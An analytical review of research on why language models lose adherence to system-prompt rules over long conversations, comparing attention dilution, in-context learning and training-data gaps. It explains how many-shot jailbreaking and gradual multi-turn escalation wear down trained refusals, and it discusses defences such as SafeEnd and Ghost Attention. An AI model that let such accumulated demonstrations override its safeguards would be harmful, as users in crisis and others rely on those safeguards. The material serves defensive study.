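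For the French rule, let $+1$ stand for French and $-1$ for English. Suppose the trained weights are $W_0 = (1, 0)$ and the new question is $x = (1, 0)$, so the prediction starts at $+1$. An English reply to an identical question has an error of $-1 - 1 = -2$ and a similarity of 1, so with $\eta = 0.1$ it moves the prediction by $-0.2$. Five such replies bring the prediction to zero, and a sixth makes it negative, which means English. An English reply to an unrelated question, $x = (0, 1)$, has a similarity of zero to the new question and doesn't change the prediction.

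The steady accumulation depends on summing the errors. Von Oswald and colleagues divide the loss by the number of examples, as is common in training. With this averaging, six identical English replies move the prediction by $-0.2$ in total, the same as one reply. So we can't tell from the equation alone whether a longer run of bad examples does more damage, the question that matters most for long conversations.

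Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to language models. They dropped the softmax from the attention formula and wrote the demonstrations' contribution as a matrix $\Delta W$ added to the matrix that the query's own text produces. They called this implicit fine-tuning and compared it with real fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, using GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six classification tasks. In-context learning also corrected 86% of the test questions that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger.

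That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. On one sentiment task, the smaller model scored 70.5% without demonstrations, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with demonstrations in its context. With demonstrations, it correctly answered 91.8% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected, which is about what its overall accuracy would predict even if in-context learning and fine-tuning had nothing in common.

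### Context as a temporary change of weights

Real attention has a softmax, and Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an equation that holds with it. In a transformer block, the attention output goes into a small feed-forward network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for a token $x$ on its own, and $A(C,x)$ the output when the context $C$ precedes it. Dherin and colleagues looked for the smallest change $\Delta W$ that would let the block do without the context and still give the same result. It is

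$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\bigl(A(C,x) - A(x)\bigr)\,A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose $W = (2, 1)$ and a positive result favours French. Without context, the token gives $A(x) = (1, 0)$ and a result of 2. A run of English replies changes the attention output to $(1, -3)$, and the result drops to $-1$. The formula gives $\Delta W = (-3, 0)$, so the altered weights are $(-1, 1)$, which also give $-1$ when applied to $(1, 0)$. A block with these weights and no context therefore gives the same result as the original block with the English replies.

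The theorem applies to any part of the context, including the system prompt. The French rule therefore amounts to one temporary change of weights, and the English replies amount to others. This complicates the idea that context outweighs training, because the rule also arrives through the context. Post-training contributes the tendency to give the rule more influence than the replies that break it.

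The equation holds exactly for any text and any weights, even those of an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues show how to write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but they note that the same rewriting works for any series of additions to a matrix. So the equation doesn't imply that English replies in the context change the model in the same direction as training on them would. The change also depends on the token $x$, so the network in effect gets a new $\Delta W$ for every token it produces, whereas fine-tuning makes a single change that stays the same for every token.

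Experiments are needed to show whether the temporary change resembles training. In transformers that Dherin and colleagues trained on linear regression, the implicit changes reduced the error about as fast as fine-tuning on the same examples, and pointed in similar directions. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the equation to every position in the text and to later blocks. Both teams ran their tests only on linear regression, not on language models.

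### Where language models depart from gradient descent

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the equivalence results concern networks unlike real language models. The regression networks learned only from sequences of worked examples, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, the key and query matrices that von Oswald and colleagues constructed would be more than 99.99% zeros, but LLaMA's actual matrices are far denser.

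Their most telling objection is that in-context learning is more sensitive to the order of examples than gradient descent is. A gradient step on a batch sums over the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. They varied more than those of models fine-tuned on the same examples, even with training methods in which order can have some effect.

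Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next tokens. Two orderings of the demonstrations gave lists that resembled each other more than either resembled the fine-tuned model's list. This result counts against treating demonstrations as equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, but it is less decisive because the model was fine-tuned for 200 passes over at most eight examples, which invites overfitting. The equations describe a single small step, so the comparison tests the one-step version only indirectly.

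Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reran part of Dai and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network as a control. An untrained network can't learn in context, so its changes should not resemble those of fine-tuning. But on the main similarity measure, it scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five tasks. On a corrected measure of attention patterns, the trained model did better, but only on three of the five.

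Deutch and colleagues also note that fine-tuning adjusts each layer using error signals from the layers above it, while a network reading its context computes each layer only from the layers below. When they devised a form of gradient descent with the same limit, the average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that a weaker correspondence between in-context learning and gradient descent may hold.

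The in-context-learning explanation of weakening instruction priorities requires only that demonstrations move a model towards the behaviour they show, that the effect grows with the number of demonstrations, and that it can override a trained disposition. It does not require gradient descent. Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning*, found all three effects in a transformer with 1.2 million parameters. They first trained it to continue the values of random polynomials, then fine-tuned it never to give a value above a set cap, as a toy version of refusal. When the context contained examples that exceeded the cap, the model began to exceed it too, and did so more often as the examples accumulated. The context contained no instruction, so the experiment does not show that demonstrations can override one, only that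 they can override a trained habit.

### Demonstrations as evidence

What the loose version lacks is a rule for how much each demonstration counts. Bayesian reasoning supplies one. Suppose a model weighs two accounts of the assistant in the conversation, one that follows the French rule and one that ignores it. Before the first demonstration, training and the system prompt together favour the rule-follower by some prior odds. Each English reply then multiplies the odds in favour of the rule-breaker by a factor $r$, which is how much likelier that reply is from a rule-breaker than from a rule-follower. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition:

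$$\ln \text{odds}(n) = \ln \text{prior odds} + n \ln r.$$

If the prior odds are 10,000 to 1 against English and each English reply doubles the odds in its favour, English becomes more likely than not after the 14th reply, because $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ and $2^{14} = 16{,}384$. With prior odds of 1,000,000 to 1, this happens after the 20th reply, so training that makes the disposition a hundred times stronger, measured in odds, delays it by only six replies. Making each demonstration less persuasive helps much more. If each reply multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 2, then with prior odds of 10,000 to 1, English becomes more likely only after the 51st reply.

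The formula also implies a sudden change. If the odds start at 10,000 to 1 against the rule-breaking account and each English reply doubles the odds in its favor, its probability is about 1% after seven replies, 9% after ten, 62% after fourteen and 93% after seventeen. A test that stopped after seven replies would find almost nothing wrong.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested this additive form on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They filled the context with up to 128 chat exchanges in which an assistant answered yes or no to statements as a persona that post-training normally suppresses, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The probability that the model's next answer would also fit the persona followed the expected S-shaped curve as the number of exchanges grew.

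They combined the demonstrations with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state to encourage or discourage a behaviour. If steering changes the prior and demonstrations supply evidence, their effects should add in the log odds, and steering should make the tipping point come earlier or later. This happened in Llama 3.1 8B, where a statistical model fitted to some steering strengths predicted the behaviour at others with a correlation of 0.98.

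The evidence grew more slowly than the simple formula predicts, in proportion to $n^{1-\alpha}$ instead of $n$. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, the tipping point in the doubling example would come at the 41st reply instead of the 14th, and with the stronger prior, at the 72nd instead of the 20th. Later demonstrations count for less, perhaps because they repeat what earlier ones showed.

Shen and colleagues' objection about order also applies here. Multiplying the same factors in a different sequence gives the same product, so the simple Bayesian formula, like a gradient step, does not depend on order. One way to fix this is to assume that the assistant's behaviour can change partway through a conversation. Recent replies would then be better evidence about the next reply than older ones, so a Bayesian calculation should weight them more heavily.

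### A scaling law with a prior in it

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the argument into a formula for the probability that a model gives to the demonstrated behaviour after $n$ demonstrations:

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{Kn}}.$$

Here $\rho_+$ is the prior for the demonstrated behaviour and $\rho_-$ is the prior for the alternative. $P_+$ is the chance of the demonstrated kind of reply under the demonstrated behaviour, and $P_-$ is its chance under the alternative. $K$ sets how much each demonstration counts, which can be more or less than one full update. Each demonstration multiplies the odds by $(P_+/P_-)^K$, as in the log-odds sum above. The formula adds that the probability levels off at $P_+$, because even under the demonstrated behaviour some replies are of the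 other kind.

Anil and colleagues had earlier described such curves with a power law, $Cn^{-\alpha} + D$, for the negative logarithm of the demonstrated behaviour's probability. Both curves in the table start at about 1% after one English reply and have a ceiling of 90%. The Bayesian curve uses prior odds of 10,000 to 1, $P_+ = 0.9$, $P_- = 0.01$ and a $K$ that doubles the odds with each reply. The power law uses $\alpha = 0.5$.

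| English replies so far | Chance of another, Bayesian law | Chance of another, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 9% | 22% |
| 14 | 56% | 27% |
| 20 | 89% | 33% |
| 100 | 90% | 57% |

Under the power law, in-context learning improves early and then ever more slowly, whereas under the Bayesian law it barely improves at first, then rises sharply and soon nears its ceiling. The Bayesian law's parameters also have meanings beyond the shape of the curve, so a developer could use them to check whether a round of post-training lowered the prior or changed the evidence per demonstration. When Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training, they found mainly a lower prior.

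Arora and colleagues first compared the Bayesian law with its rivals on small transformers they had trained on sequences from five known random processes. When they fitted each law to whole curves, the laws did about equally well. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the smallest error, 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. On seven instruction-trained models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore call the Bayesian account compatible with how models behave, and do not claim to have proved it. These results don't settle whether a model would stop following the French rule suddenly or gradually.

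### One safe demonstration against thirty-two

If harmful demonstrations act like training, a good demonstration should act like training in the opposite direction. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then asks a new harmful question. As the number of exchanges rose from 1 to 16, the internal state of two open models at the final token moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests, which the models refuse, towards the region typical of harmless ones.

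Chen and colleagues interpret the movement as implicit fine-tuning on harmful data. Their remedy, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange after the attacker's question, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant refuses. Against 32 harmful demonstrations, SafeEnd cut the attack's success rate on one set of harmful requests from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 10.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the baseline figures are uncertain. For Qwen2.5 7B without a defence, the main results give 39.5% at 32 demonstrations, but a later comparison gives 22.0% at 32 and 39.5% only at 256. Either way, Qwen's rate with SafeEnd was 3.5% or lower.

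The fine-tuning theory doesn't explain why a single exchange should be enough. In a plain sum, one safe demonstration would cancel roughly one harmful one. Chen and colleagues answer that safety training ties many kinds of harmful request to a narrow range of refusals, so a refusal produces an unusually large correction. But the correction should then be large wherever the refusal stands, and it wasn't:

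| Position of the safe exchange | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| none | 63.5% |
| before the harmful demonstrations | 58.0% |
| in the middle of them | 42.5% |
| after the attacker's question | 4.2% |

Recency accounts for this pattern at least as well, since the same exchange goes from nearly useless to nearly sufficient as it gets closer to the reply. The exchange's position also conflicts with the theory's claim that the safe exchange moves the representation of the attacker's question back into the refusal region. In these models a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so an exchange that follows the question can change the reply but not the question's own representation. Chen and colleagues' formula also divides the combined effect of the harmful demonstrations by their number, so for identical demonstrations it wouldn't predict a stronger attack with a longer context.

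Recency can't be the whole explanation, though. A model that only copied the latest reply would refuse everything, but Llama with SafeEnd still solved 77.8% of a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 78.1% without it. Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%. The final refusal mainly affected requests that resembled the one in the safe exchange, which is reminiscent of the similarity term in the gradient-step equation. Some of the resemblance may be superficial, since the questions in the harmful demonstrations and the safe exchange all begin with "How can I".

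A recent instruction doesn't always work as well as this recent demonstration did. In VerIFY, after 50 turns of disobedient replies, Llama 3 70B mostly broke the rule even when the last message repeated it. The two results come from different models and rules, and post-training reinforces refusing harmful requests much more than avoiding the letter "q". A fairer comparison would replace SafeEnd's refusal with a safety instruction that includes no example. If the attack then failed just as often, being recent would matter more than being a demonstration.

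### How a conversation supplies its own demonstrations

Each time the model slips into English in the French conversation, that reply stays in the context as an example for the next one, so nobody has to plant English replies. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found this imitation in agents, which are models that act over many steps. While producing a reply, the agents attended strongly to matching places in their earlier replies, and they tended to repeat earlier actions when exploring would have worked better. In identical situations, this tendency was stronger when the context held a longer history.

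Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how a model's own mistakes affect its later accuracy. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one or more words per turn, and asked for the running total. They then altered the history to make a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong, and measured how often the models updated the total correctly at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was right, the models were less accurate than at the start, which points to an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this further drop comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

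Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason in writing before they answer were largely unaffected by their earlier mistakes. Testing on arithmetic may overstate this resistance, because a model can recompute a sum from scratch but can't calculate whether it should keep writing in French.

Errors in the context can make a model fail problems it otherwise solves reliably. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solved each problem with and without mistakes in the preceding conversation. After two wrong assistant turns, the correlation between the two success rates was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's success rate on a problem in a clean context was therefore a poor predictor of its success rate after the mistakes.

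Under the Bayesian account, slips need not reduce average adherence, because replies that keep the rule are evidence too. Suppose the rule is to reply in French. A rule-follower writes English 1% of the time and a rule-breaker 90% of the time, and the model assigns a 5% probability to the replies coming from the rule-breaker. Its next reply then has a 5.5% chance of being in English. If it is, the chance that the following reply is English rises to 74%. If it isn't, that chance drops to 1.5%. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is still 5.5%. It stays there at every later turn, as long as the model draws its replies from these probabilities and gets no evidence from anyone else, even though some conversations would slide into English and others would settle firmly into French.

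Yet average adherence does fall, as it did in SEQUOR, where the models wrote every reply themselves, so something must make violations more likely. The user's messages could do this, since they arrive in English at every turn, and the tested chatbot in Li and colleagues' experiment picked up its partner's way of writing. Models may also give a violation more weight than a correct reply, or weight recent replies so heavily that one violation outweighs many earlier correct ones. Gemma 2 27B behaved somewhat like this in VerIFY, where one planted violation halved its compliance five turns later.

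VerIFY also reports a result that demonstrations can't explain. When every earlier reply obeyed the rule, each turn added another example of obedience, so compliance should have risen. It did rise for Llama 3 70B when the context contained no instruction. But when the first message contained the instruction, compliance fell for both Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 27B. Something else must have weakened the instruction's effect faster than the examples could reinforce it.

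## The training-data explanation

The training-data explanation attributes the weakening to a gap in post-training. In its strongest form, it holds that a model learns to prioritise its system prompt only at the lengths and turn counts in its training data, so its behaviour beyond them, at turn 50 for example, depends on how the network happens to generalise. Published figures support the premise that long training examples are scarce. Showing that this scarcity causes the decline is much harder, because models apply many trained habits in situations that their training never included.

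### What the training loss leaves open

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the desired replies:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(c,\,y)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c).$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $c$ is a context, $y$ is the desired reply, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid c)$ is the probability the model gives that reply. Only contexts in $D$ enter the sum. Suppose $D$ has no conversation longer than five turns, and two models behave identically through turn 5. One still answers in French at turn 50, while the other switches to English at turn 6. Their losses are equal, so minimizing the loss does not favor either one. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, because the grader scores only replies in conversations that developers supply or simulate.

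*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that spread a harmful goal over several turns, proves a general version of this. It defines a conversation's risk as the expected number of unsafe replies in $T$ turns. Two models with the same training loss can differ in risk by $T$, with one never giving an unsafe reply and the other giving one at every turn. The proof applies to any method that trains on a finite set of contexts, including the paper's own.

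They also worked out when short training does carry over. Let $Q_0$ be the probability that the next token is unsafe before training, and $Q_1$ the same probability afterwards. Training on a short example $s$ lowers this probability by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$. Now take a long conversation $\ell$ with the same harmful intent, and suppose that moving between $s$ and $\ell$ costs at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, both before and after training. Then

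$$Q_1(\ell) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q_1(s) \le e^{\varepsilon-\Delta} Q_0(s) \le e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta} Q_0(\ell).$$

If training makes a violation 100 times rarer in short contexts and $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3, violations in the long conversation become at least 11 times rarer. If $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 10, no reduction is guaranteed, although the model may still behave well. The strong form of the training-data explanation amounts to a claim that $\varepsilon$ is large for long conversations, which has to be tested empirically because it can't be determined from the loss function.

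Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If a model has a constant 1% chance of breaking a rule on each turn, it will break the rule at least once in 4.9% of five-turn conversations and 39.5% of 50-turn ones, even though its tendency to follow the rule hasn't weakened. The declines in SEQUOR and VerIFY need a further explanation, because those benchmarks score adherence at particular turns.

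### How long the training conversations are

Anthropic's HH-RLHF is a widely used public preference dataset, in which people compare two replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose the more helpful reply at each step or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta measured the length of these conversations and of those in its own preference data. It published similar figures for Llama 3 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

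| Training data | Average turns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 3.0 | 252 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 3.0 | 153 |
| Llama 2, preference data | 3.9 | 799 |
| Llama 3, preference data | 3.8 | 1,042 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning data | 4.7 | 846 |
| Llama 3, long-context part of the fine-tuning data | 6.7 | 38,136 |

These are averages, so some conversations are longer, but a 50-turn VerIFY conversation has more than ten times as many turns as the average Llama 3 fine-tuning example. Over the 14 batches of preference data that Meta collected for Llama 2, the average example grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens because the messages became longer, while the average number of turns barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.3.

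Long-context examples make up 0.11% of Llama 3's fine-tuning examples but about 5% of the tokens, because each one is so long. Meta computes the loss only on the reply, however, so these examples supply about 0.3% of the tokens that the model learns to produce. They also have little to do with instruction priority. People find it tedious to read and annotate such long texts, so Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 generate summaries, questions about documents, and exercises on code repositories.

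Safety data is often shorter still. *BeaverTails* (2023) has labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs, with no surrounding conversation. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares safety datasets for models that read both images and text. Two of them, SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V, together have about 131,000 examples, all single-turn. Three multi-turn collections average four turns, and the paper's own training sets average six to seven, with a maximum of ten.

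Datasets for training the instruction hierarchy follow the same pattern. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), each example is one system prompt and one user message, rewritten from an existing instruction-following dataset so that the two agree or conflict. In the sample tasks that Guo and colleagues published for IH-Challenge, the attack is also a single user message. A model could learn to solve all of them without following a system prompt past the first turn.

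The figures are less complete for the models people use most. Meta's table covers the data meant to make Llama 3 helpful, not its safety data, and no comparable statistics appear to be public for GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Some developers state the lengths they train on. The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens for MiniMax-01, and no long-context post-training for Microsoft's phi-4. But a maximum length doesn't show how many of the long examples have a system prompt that somebody tries to override or that the model could forget. The premise is therefore well established for public datasets and Llama models up to 2024, but is conjecture for the leading models of 2026.

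### Long reading, short practice

Developers extend the context window and train instruction priority in different stages, on different texts. Meta first pretrained Llama 3 405B on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, then lengthened the window to 128,000 tokens in six steps, using about 800 billion tokens of text. Meta judged that the model had adapted to each new length when its performance on short texts had recovered and it could find a sentence planted in a long one. Neither check tests whether the model obeys an instruction when later text conflicts with it. Meta then began post-training, using the much shorter examples in the table.

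Training gives a model extensive practice at using information from far back in a text, but very little at treating a distant instruction as binding. Retrieval, learned in pretraining, extends over the whole context window, but the priority given to instructions is learned in post-training and may not extend as far. This could explain why models break constraints that they can still recite.

The gap can also occur at token positions the model has seen in training. A 50-turn VerIFY conversation runs to about 4,700 tokens, well inside the 8,192-token sequences of Llama 3's early pretraining. But training examples rarely combine a late reply, an instruction thousands of tokens back, and a loss that depends on whether the reply obeys it. In Llama 2's fine-tuning, for example, Meta filled each 4,096-token sequence by joining unrelated examples end to end, so many replies appeared at high positions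 with their own instructions close by. If attention could cross from one example to the next, this may even have trained the network to treat distant text as usually irrelevant. Experiments that change token positions without adding text can test whether position itself matters.

There is some direct evidence that post-training on short examples can damage behaviour in long contexts. When Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on short data alone, the model lost a significant part of the long-context ability it had gained in pretraining. Mixing in 0.1% synthetic long examples gave the best balance between short and long tasks. Length therefore matters in post-training, but since so few long examples were needed, it is risky to assume that a dataset has too few just because they make up a small share of it. Later preference training used only short examples and did not harm long-context performance. Meta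 suggests this may be because it involved fewer steps.

Meta found that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages, so it had to collect safety data for each one. Some languages benefited from the others' data, while others needed more of their own. Trained behavior can therefore fail to carry over to languages that the training data neglects, even when the model reads them well. This doesn't establish that the same happens with long contexts.

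### How far short training carries

Several results count against the strong form of the view. After training on IH-Challenge, GPT-5-Mini also did better on an internal OpenAI test of multi-turn conversations that people had written while trying to break earlier models. Its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer. The learned priorities evidently extended beyond the single exchanges in the published examples. Guo and colleagues don't report how long the test conversations were, so the gain might have disappeared well before turn 50.

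*TRACE* is also a training method, and its data is all single-turn. Across five open models and seven multi-turn attacks, Li, Li and colleagues lowered the attacks' average success rate to 29.0%, compared with 52.8% for earlier methods. The improvement came from choosing which tokens within a reply to reinforce or suppress. Some of the weakness in multi-turn safety must therefore come from how developers use short examples rather than from their shortness, though a 29% failure rate is still high.

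Hu and colleagues' results let us compare single-turn and multi-turn training on the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. TIS is an existing single-turn safety dataset. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Training | Safety, single-turn tests | Safety, multi-turn tests |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond the base model | 48.3 | 12.6 |
| single-turn (TIS) | 73.2 | 26.9 |
| multi-turn (SaFeR-Steer) | 81.8 | 55.6 |

Single-turn training added 25 points on single-turn tests and 14 on multi-turn ones. Multi-turn training added 34 and 43 points, respectively. The gains from single-turn training carried over only partly to multi-turn tests, while those from multi-turn training carried over well to single-turn tests. The comparison favours SaFeR-Steer, though, because Hu and colleagues used the same procedure to build its training conversations and most of the test conversations. The two methods also differ in much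 more than turn count. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *LongSafety* that short safety data improved safety on long documents less than long data did.

### Ghost Attention

Meta ran into the problem while building Llama 2. Its early chat models forgot an instruction such as "act as" a public figure after a few turns. The remedy, Ghost Attention, has a name that suggests a change to the network, but it changes only the fine-tuning data. The procedure was as follows:

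1. Take an existing conversation and an instruction that should hold throughout, such as "Speak in French".
2. Attach the instruction to every user message, and have the latest version of the model write a reply.
3. Delete the instruction from every message except the first.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce the same reply from this altered conversation, computing the loss only on the last turn.

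The model learns to respond late in a conversation as if someone had just repeated the instruction. Training leaves the earlier replies out of the loss because they may ignore the instruction, and the model would otherwise learn to ignore it too. Meta drew the instructions from three categories (hobbies, languages and public figures), combined them at random, and shortened half of them, so that "Always act as Napoleon from now" became "Figure: Napoleon".

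Human evaluators then gave the model a persona or hobby in the first message and later asked about it directly.

| Turn | Without Ghost Attention | With Ghost Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

Meta tested only up to turn 20, and all the conversations were shorter than 4,048 tokens. In examples, the model also kept following instructions of a kind absent from the training, such as always answering in haiku. After the training, attention to the system message stayed high for more of the dialogue in Meta's plots, which fits the earlier idea that post-training can raise the score margin.

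The result is strong evidence that nothing in the architecture forced the model to forget the instruction by turn 6. It is weaker evidence that a shortage of long examples caused the forgetting, because training can also compensate for a problem with another cause. If the earlier replies did not follow the instruction, the data trained the model to resist bad demonstrations as well as to follow the instruction at late turns.

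The perfect scores also overstate how well Ghost Attention worked. Meta introduced it after the third of five rounds of reinforcement learning, so the released chat models presumably include it. Yet in the two-chatbot experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted from its system prompt within eight rounds of conversation, even though the experiment's prompts included languages to use and characters to play, much like those Meta had trained on. A question such as "What is your favorite hobby?" prompts the model to refer back to the instruction, whereas the probe questions in the two-chatbot experiment did not mention the rule, and the other chatbot's messages followed a different rule.

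To train Llama 3 to follow system prompts throughout a conversation, Meta had annotators write system prompts, talk with the models, and judge how consistently the models followed the prompts. Meta used these judgments in every stage of post-training. But the conversations belong to a category of preference data that averages 4.1 turns, so probably few of them were very long.

Newer methods generate the conversations during training. In SaFeR-Steer, a second model acts as the user, adapts each attack to the last reply, and scores every turn between 0 and 1. The reward for a conversation combines the worst turn with the average:

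$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{r}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a ten-turn conversation with nine perfect replies and one complete failure earns 0.45, compared with 0.9 under a plain average. A late failure therefore halves the reward, however good the earlier turns were. Ghost Attention trained one late reply in a prewritten conversation, whereas here the model must deal with the consequences of its own earlier replies.

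### What OpenAI reported about ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) is the plainest statement by a developer that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI published it after cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute mental health crises. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. The post gives no measurements and doesn't explain why this happens, so its mention of training isn't evidence for the training-data explanation.

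The statement helps in comparing the explanations because a trained refusal is stored in the weights and needs no rule in the context. If such a refusal weakens when the context contains no instruction to refuse, fading attention to an instruction can't be the cause. ChatGPT does have a system prompt, so fading attention can't be fully ruled out in its case. Meta's testers saw a similar problem in Llama 3 when users started with a mild request and gradually escalated. Once the model had produced a harmful reply, it had difficulty recovering, which seems more like an effect of demonstrations than of missing training data.

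OpenAI's first measures partly bypassed the model's weakness. A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that OpenAI would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* then described both new training, developed with clinicians, to help the model recognise distress and reminders for users to take breaks in long sessions.

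In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported new policies and training aimed at warning signs that emerge over a conversation. In difficult long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation into another. It didn't publish conversation lengths or starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also measured a somewhat different skill, noticing that an earlier message changes the meaning of a later request, and a model could improve at this and still stop following the French rule.

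### Whether missing training needs a push

The main objection is that scarce training data explains why training did not prevent the decline, but not what moves behaviour away from the instruction. A model without practice at turn 50 might do anything there, such as answer in German or follow the rule more rigidly than before. Actual models drift towards the language and style of the conversation, and a lack of data doesn't explain why they drift that way.

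Defenders of the explanation can reply that nothing has to push the model away from its instructions at context lengths post-training didn't cover, because pretraining already supplies a default. A pretrained network continues an English conversation in English. Suppose the default odds are 20 to 1 in favour of English, and post-training multiplies the odds of French by 2,000 when a rule to reply in French is nearby. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of French. If the multiplier drops to 20 by turn 50, where the model had no post-training, the odds are even. The trained correction has weakened, while the tendency towards English has stayed the same since the first turn.

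This explains the direction of the change well, but not why the correction should weaken at an untrained length rather than persist, as it partly did in GPT-5-Mini. Dilution could be the reason, if the correction depends on attention to the rule. The default itself comes from in-context learning, since the network continues in English because the conversation is in English. Scarce training data may therefore be the condition that lets the other two mechanisms weaken instruction priorities, which would make it part of the same causal explanation rather than a rival to them.

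Defenders of this explanation also have to specify what the training data lacked. The gap can't simply be late turns, because models in SEQUOR followed a replacement constraint at turn 41 about as well as an original one at turn 1. A lack of examples with long distances between an instruction and the reply could contribute, but it wouldn't explain why Llama 3 70B, in VerIFY, complied far less after disobedient replies than after obedient ones when the instruction was equally far back. Defenders could add that conversations full of violations are also rare in training, which is probably true. But an explanation that can be extended this way could account for any failure after the fact. Its defenders therefore need to name the missing kind of example before the test, then show that a model trained on it keeps following the French rule while a model trained on equally many short examples does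 not.

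## Where the three explanations predict different things

Because tokens, turns and demonstrations rise together in an ordinary conversation, a decline in adherence fits all three explanations. Suppose an experimenter writes the history of the French conversation so that the assistant answers every question in English. By turn 26 the context holds 25 English replies and about 2,350 tokens of chat, and by turn 50 it holds 49 replies and about 4,600 tokens. To tell the explanations apart, the experimenter has to change one of these quantities while holding the others constant.

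### One equation with a term for each explanation

A simple model shows how little the falling curve reveals. Bigelow and colleagues provide the template, because in their formula separate influences on behaviour add up in the log odds. If $p$ is the probability that the next reply is in French, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b - \delta\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{t}{Pe^{m}}\right) - \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha} - \tau\,\ln\frac{k}{k^*}.$$

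The first term, $b$, is the strength of the trained disposition at the first turn. The second term represents dilution. Its bracketed expression is 1 divided by the system prompt's attention share, so when $\delta = 1$ the odds of French fall in proportion to that share. In the third term, $n$ is the number of English replies minus the number of French ones, so the term changes sign if French replies outnumber English ones. The last term represents missing training, where $k$ is the turn number and $k^*$ is the number of turns that post-training covered. It is zero until $k$ exceeds $k^*$.

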